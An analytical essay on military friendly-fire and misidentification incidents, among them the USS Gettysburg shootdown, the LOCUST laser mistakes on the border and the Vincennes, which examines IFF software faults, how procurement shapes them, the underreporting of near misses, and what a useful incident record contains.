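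On the carrier, the group's lawyer noticed that what the crew had called a missile carried the marking of a friendly aircraft. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer on watch still did not order a halt for almost five minutes. Under what the Navy calls command by negation, the cruiser could act unless a senior officer overruled it. This resembles supervised operation, with a ship's crew in place of the machine. At one missile every 40 seconds, the cruiser could have launched seven more in five minutes after the first. The cruiser's crew, rather than their supervisors, limited the damage by launching only one more, although they also targeted a third jet.

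The cruiser and the carrier had little practice together. The Gettysburg spent only seven of the 45 days before the accident with the strike group. One of the group's officers told investigators that they had never had the chance to find out what didn't work and try something else.

### The captain and the software

Investigators mostly blamed the captain. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes their conclusion that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the accident, and that the admiral in command should have stopped the second shot. Breaking Defense (2025) adds that the crew relied too heavily on the ship's technology.

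When the Navy released the report in December 2025, a senior officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "across the board" and not limited to cruisers. By then, the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting the IFF problem and other faults in Aegis. The Gettysburg had the latest version of Aegis, according to the American Homefront Project (2025), so outdated software was probably not the explanation.

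The two findings are compatible. The fault explains why the crew might get no reply from a friendly jet, and the poor handover explains why they misinterpreted the lack of a reply. Neither explains why nobody telephoned the carrier. Other ships had the same fault without shooting down their own jets, so the fault can't be the whole cause. But correcting the software would protect more people than replacing the captain, because it would make every ship that uses the software safer, not just one.

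U.S. Fleet Forces Command's press release, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), omits this. It attributes the accident to too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group, and mentions neither IFF nor software. Another navy with similar equipment might have read it and retrained its crews without checking the equipment.

The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, went further than the press release, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the strike group from its equipment and its lack of proficiency. His admission suggests that someone could have acted weeks earlier, for example by keeping the cruiser out of the air defence role until its IFF worked.

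### The opposite error at Tower 22

On 28 January 2024, a drone hit Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding dozens. In *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*, Baldor and Madhani (2024) reported a preliminary account from two unnamed officials. The officials said an American drone was returning to the base at the same time and the defenders may have confused the two, so nobody tried to shoot the attacker down. This account came a day after the attack and does not show whether a person or a program made the mistake.

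If that account is right, the defenders in both accidents relied on an expectation about their own aircraft instead of proof of identity. The Gettysburg's crew believed that every friendly jet had landed, and the defenders of Tower 22 expected a friendly drone. A shared, current list of friendly aircraft in the air would have helped in both cases.

Shukla reports that after the Gettysburg accident the Navy tightened its air defence procedures and cut flight operations sharply. Stricter procedures reduce attacks on friendly aircraft but let more hostile ones through, so investigators should test each correction against both kinds of incident. At the air base, engineers could replay one recording of a friendly aircraft that the software labelled hostile and one of a hostile drone that it missed.

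### Two mistakes with anti-drone lasers

Incidents involving directed-energy weapons have already occurred. In early February 2026, US Customs and Border Protection used a laser on loan from the Army against what its staff took for a smugglers' drone. Several reports said the target was a party balloon. The agency had not notified the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which closed the airspace over El Paso, Texas, for a few hours.

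About two weeks later, the military used a laser to shoot down a "seemingly threatening" drone near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles from El Paso. The drone belonged to Customs and Border Protection, according to lawmakers cited by Fortune (2026). Altman and Newdick (2026), in *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small*, identify the weapon in both incidents as LOCUST, made by AeroVironment. They date the second incident to Wednesday, 25 February, while Fortune dates it to Thursday.

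The mistaken identity is well established, but its cause is not. Software might have labelled the drone a threat, or an operator might have judged it to be one from its course. The crew may also not have been told where the border agency was flying. In that case, even a perfect classifier would have helped little, since smugglers can buy the same drone models as the government. Three members of Congress blamed poor coordination between the agencies. The joint statement by the Pentagon, the border agency and the FAA said the engagement took place far from populated areas, which is relevant to the danger from the beam but does not help explain the mistake.

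Two wrong targets in about two weeks should worry an assessor more than either one alone. Different organisations fired, so one bad crew is unlikely to explain both. The balloon incident did little harm, and investigators could have treated it as a warning and checked who else had these lasers and what lists of friendly drones those users received.

Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon and the FAA tested an anti-drone laser together in New Mexico in March. The manufacturer reported that the shutoff worked in that trial, but this does not show that a crew can tell whose drone it is aiming at. CBS News reported that another laser later brought down drones along the border, but the number destroyed is good news only if someone checked who owned them.

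### The shootdowns of March and December 2026

In early March 2026, in the first days of the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. Nobody died, and both governments acknowledged that it was friendly fire. In early reports, unnamed sources blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter, while others suspected a Patriot battery. In December, an Associated Press report attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences.

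New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) linked the incident to artificial intelligence four days after it happened, though the article acknowledges that the public may never know whether software, people or both were at fault. A software fault could explain three losses at once, but so could one person repeating a mistake or one wrong entry in a flight plan. Investigators would need the IFF recordings from both sides to tell these causes apart.

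They would also need to interview the aircrew quickly. One of the pilots shot down over Kuwait was hit again over Iran about a month later, this time by a surface-to-air missile, according to CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down*. A rescue team recovered him.

On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz after another American aircraft fired on it. KSL's *F-16 crashed in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting' by another US aircraft* reports that the pilot ejected and was in good condition, and that Iran had earlier launched drones and missiles at ships and American forces. The military announced an investigation but did not give a cause. So far, neither case is evidence about automated weapons. Both fit a pattern from the Red Sea and from Iraq in 2003, in which crews under missile attack mistook friendly aircraft for a threat,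 but the similarity does not establish what caused them.

### Ding's case against the way armed forces buy software

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that even an investigation that looks beyond the captain may stop too soon. In *Machine Failing*, he traces military accidents to the way armed forces bought the software, sometimes decades earlier. Under the waterfall method, officials fix the requirements before a contractor designs and writes the program. Its users try it only near the end, when changes are slow and expensive.

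Ding expects this to cause accidents in three ways. Crews receive confusing displays because nobody watched them use an early version. Developers don't learn how crews will actually operate the system. When testers find a hazard, the project is too far along for anyone to remove it.

In 1991, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The battery's computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Ding argues that this was not what Perrow calls a normal accident, because people already understood the fault. Better discipline in the battery would not have removed the fault.

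His most detailed case is the cruiser USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking jet might. In the 1970s, Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, had pushed for a display of how fast an aircraft was gaining or losing height, but the Navy's ships did not get one. Operators had to work out the difference between two readings in their heads or on paper during combat. Jaffe recalls that the Navy discussed the written requirements with the developers in a single meeting of a few hours.

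A second explanation involves the numbers that Aegis assigned to the aircraft it tracked. According to one reconstruction, the system automatically gave the airliner a new number and reassigned the old one to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would have heard that the aircraft was descending. If this is what happened, the software and the sailors both provided accurate information, but about the wrong aircraft. An alert whenever a number changed might have prevented the confusion.

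In the 153-page official report on the Vincennes, Ding counted more than 70 references to the captain and none to RCA. He thinks boards of inquiry generally avoid the subject because the officers who sit on them do not want to implicate senior procurement officials.

He finds the same pattern in two later cases. In 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker, and ten sailors died. The ship was steered with touch screens that crews disliked and regularly switched off, and the Navy had not consulted its own specialists in the design of controls. The Navy dismissed the ship's top officers but held nobody responsible for the software. Even before the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, pilots were afraid to fly near the batteries because the radars locked on to them so often.

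For comparison, Ding describes software that worked during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. The US Air Force planned flights with a program that its own developers had built in short cycles, with constant feedback from users. When the number of flights overloaded the program, the developers corrected it within 12 hours.

The Vincennes and McCain cases are persuasive about display design, but the general theory has less support. Ding chose three accidents and one success, all American, and the success was a planning tool used in a single 17-day operation. He did not compare accident rates under the two ways of developing software. Counting mentions of a contractor measures what a board discussed and doesn't establish what caused the accident. Frequent changes to a weapon's software would also leave less time to test each version.

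### Testing the argument on the Gettysburg

The best support for Ding comes from Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, published before the Navy released its report, he wrote that the Gettysburg had received a rushed program with faults that nobody disclosed to its crew. Inside the computer, these faults held up IFF replies and friendly aircraft's position reports. One operator had identified the jet from its radar signal and pressed a button to report it, but the message got stuck. Eyer says engineers had known about that problem since 2021.

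If Eyer is right, the accident fits the third part of Ding's theory, in which a known hazard reaches the crew because removing it would delay the project. The Navy later confirmed that the IFF software was faulty across the fleet. But Eyer relied on unnamed sources, and a senior officer told reporters that the Navy "discovered" how widespread the problem was, which suggests officials had not known its full extent.

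Other evidence fits Ding's theory less well. Ding holds that the contract process blocks feedback from users, but some of the feedback on the Gettysburg never left the ship. The strike group never learned of the failures in the log, and a developer can't correct faults that crews don't report. Procurement also doesn't explain the missed rehearsal or the five minutes without an order. Eyer himself says that either of two operators who had identified the jet could have spoken up.

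The developer's records could help settle the matter. If ships had reported the IFF fault for years and the correction had to wait for the next version, Ding's theory would explain much of the accident. If nobody had reported it, the Navy's explanation, which focuses on training and procedure, would be stronger. For now, the Gettysburg accident supports Ding's advice to investigate how the software was made more than it supports his claim that the main cause lies there. Business Insider reports that the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the ship's ability to exchange and match aircraft tracks early in the deployment, so at least some officials knew of a serious problem before the ship went into combat.

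### Why near misses go unreported

When a reset clears a fault, the trouble seems to be over, and after a week of 11 failures a day, another one seems unremarkable. The Gettysburg's crew had a further reason not to report the problem. The strike group's commander had written in his standing orders that he expected every ship to have fully working IFF, so reporting failures would have meant admitting that the ship did not meet the standard. He might have learned more if he had ordered a daily count of failures.

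A serious error can also go unnoticed when luck prevents any damage. In February 2024, a German warship mistakenly fired at an American drone over the Red Sea, but the missiles did not reach it because the ship's radar malfunctioned. A count of aircraft lost would omit this incident, though the crew's error was the same as if the missiles had destroyed the drone.

Leaving out near misses makes it much harder to notice that a system is getting worse. Suppose the air base's software labels ten friendly aircraft hostile in an average month, and nine of these errors end without a launch. An update then doubles the error rate. If the base counts only wrong launches, the average rises from one a month to two. But chance would produce two or more wrong launches in about 26 per cent of months without the update, so commanders could easily dismiss a bad month. If the base counts every false label,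 the average rises from 10 to 20. Without the update, chance would produce 20 or more in only about 0.3 per cent of months, so the base could detect the change within a month, possibly before anyone died. Both percentages assume that the errors occur independently.

### Secrecy and changes of name

The Navy blacked out the names of those responsible and any punishments. "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world," a senior officer told reporters. Withholding names is defensible because witnesses are more likely to admit mistakes if the public will not learn who made them, and details of how a ship identifies aircraft could help an enemy. But the public version also omits many of the investigators' conclusions, and members of Congress cannot judge whether more money for maintenance or training would have helped unless they know the causes.

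Other crews with the same equipment need the full account most. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, advised sending it to dozens of Navy units and commands. That would do more for safety than a press conference, provided that allied navies with similar systems also receive the parts that concern them.

Delay also does damage. The military's first announcement mentioned only the jet that the Gettysburg hit. The Navy did not publish its investigation of the near miss on the second jet until almost a year later, after details had appeared on social media. Investigators found that the aircrew were upset because they saw nothing being done to prevent it from happening again.

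The Navy can review one event in several ways at once. Breaking Defense describes a legal inquiry, an assessment of the deployed force and a separate collection of safety lessons. Keeping the safety review apart from the legal one should encourage people to talk, but outsiders may never see the review most concerned with prevention. The Naval Safety Command's public reading room lists "None" under its heading for redacted safety investigation reports.

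A change of vocabulary can make incidents hard to find even when the reports are public. On 6 December 2026, two days after the loss of the F-16, the Pentagon's chief spokesman announced that the department would replace "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting". Anyone who searches for the new term will miss the Gettysburg and the Patriot cases unless someone adds it to the older records. The new term is also ambiguous, since it could equally describe a strike on the wrong building. It also implies that targeting failed before investigators know whether it did. Neither term covers Tower 22, because the defenders there apparently failed to fire.

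Familiar words can also mislead. In the Navy, an incoming captain relieves the outgoing one at any change of command, but readers may take "relieved" to mean dismissed. Marine Corps Times wrote that the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, "was relieved from his post" in January 2025. Officials said he left on schedule and under regular circumstances, according to *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025).

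### What a usable incident record contains

A record is useful if an engineer who was not there can reproduce the failure and a commander elsewhere can tell whether it might happen to them. Neither needs the crew's names. The table shows a record for an invented incident at the fictional air base.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | One launcher fired six interceptors at a friendly transport aircraft, and all missed |
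| Label and truth | The software displayed "hostile", but the aircraft was friendly |
| Versions | Software installed nine days earlier, with that morning's IFF codes |
| Condition of equipment | The IFF receiver had reset twice in the past hour, and the supervisor did not know |
| Time | The supervisor noticed after 12 seconds and halted the launcher after 30 |
| Workload | One supervisor for 40 launchers, seven hours into a shift |
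| Exposure | 10,000 friendly passes that month, with ten false labels and one wrong engagement |
| Other units | All 40 launchers have this version, and each repeats the error in a replay |
| Correction | A missing IFF reply now produces the label "unknown" |
| Proof of correction | The replay no longer triggers a launch, and the software still detects recorded attacks |

Armed forces may find the exposure entry tedious to collect, but nobody can calculate an error rate without it.

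The entry on workload helps investigators tell whether a supervisor was tired or the job was impossible. If records from several bases show that supervisors overseeing 40 launchers take 30 seconds to stop a fault and those overseeing ten take 15, the army has a reason to add staff that it would not get from a finding that one person reacted too slowly.

The developer and every unit with the same software should receive every record, including those of incidents in which nobody fired. Outsiders could get a version without the IFF codes and performance limits. All versions should carry the same incident number and list both the old and new names for the type of event.

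The record should stay open until testers have tried the correction on the weapon itself. For the air base, one successful replay is not enough, because engineers could have made the software recognise that particular recording. Testers should also fly friendly aircraft past with their IFF switched off, while the launchers are disconnected, and repeat the flights after each update.
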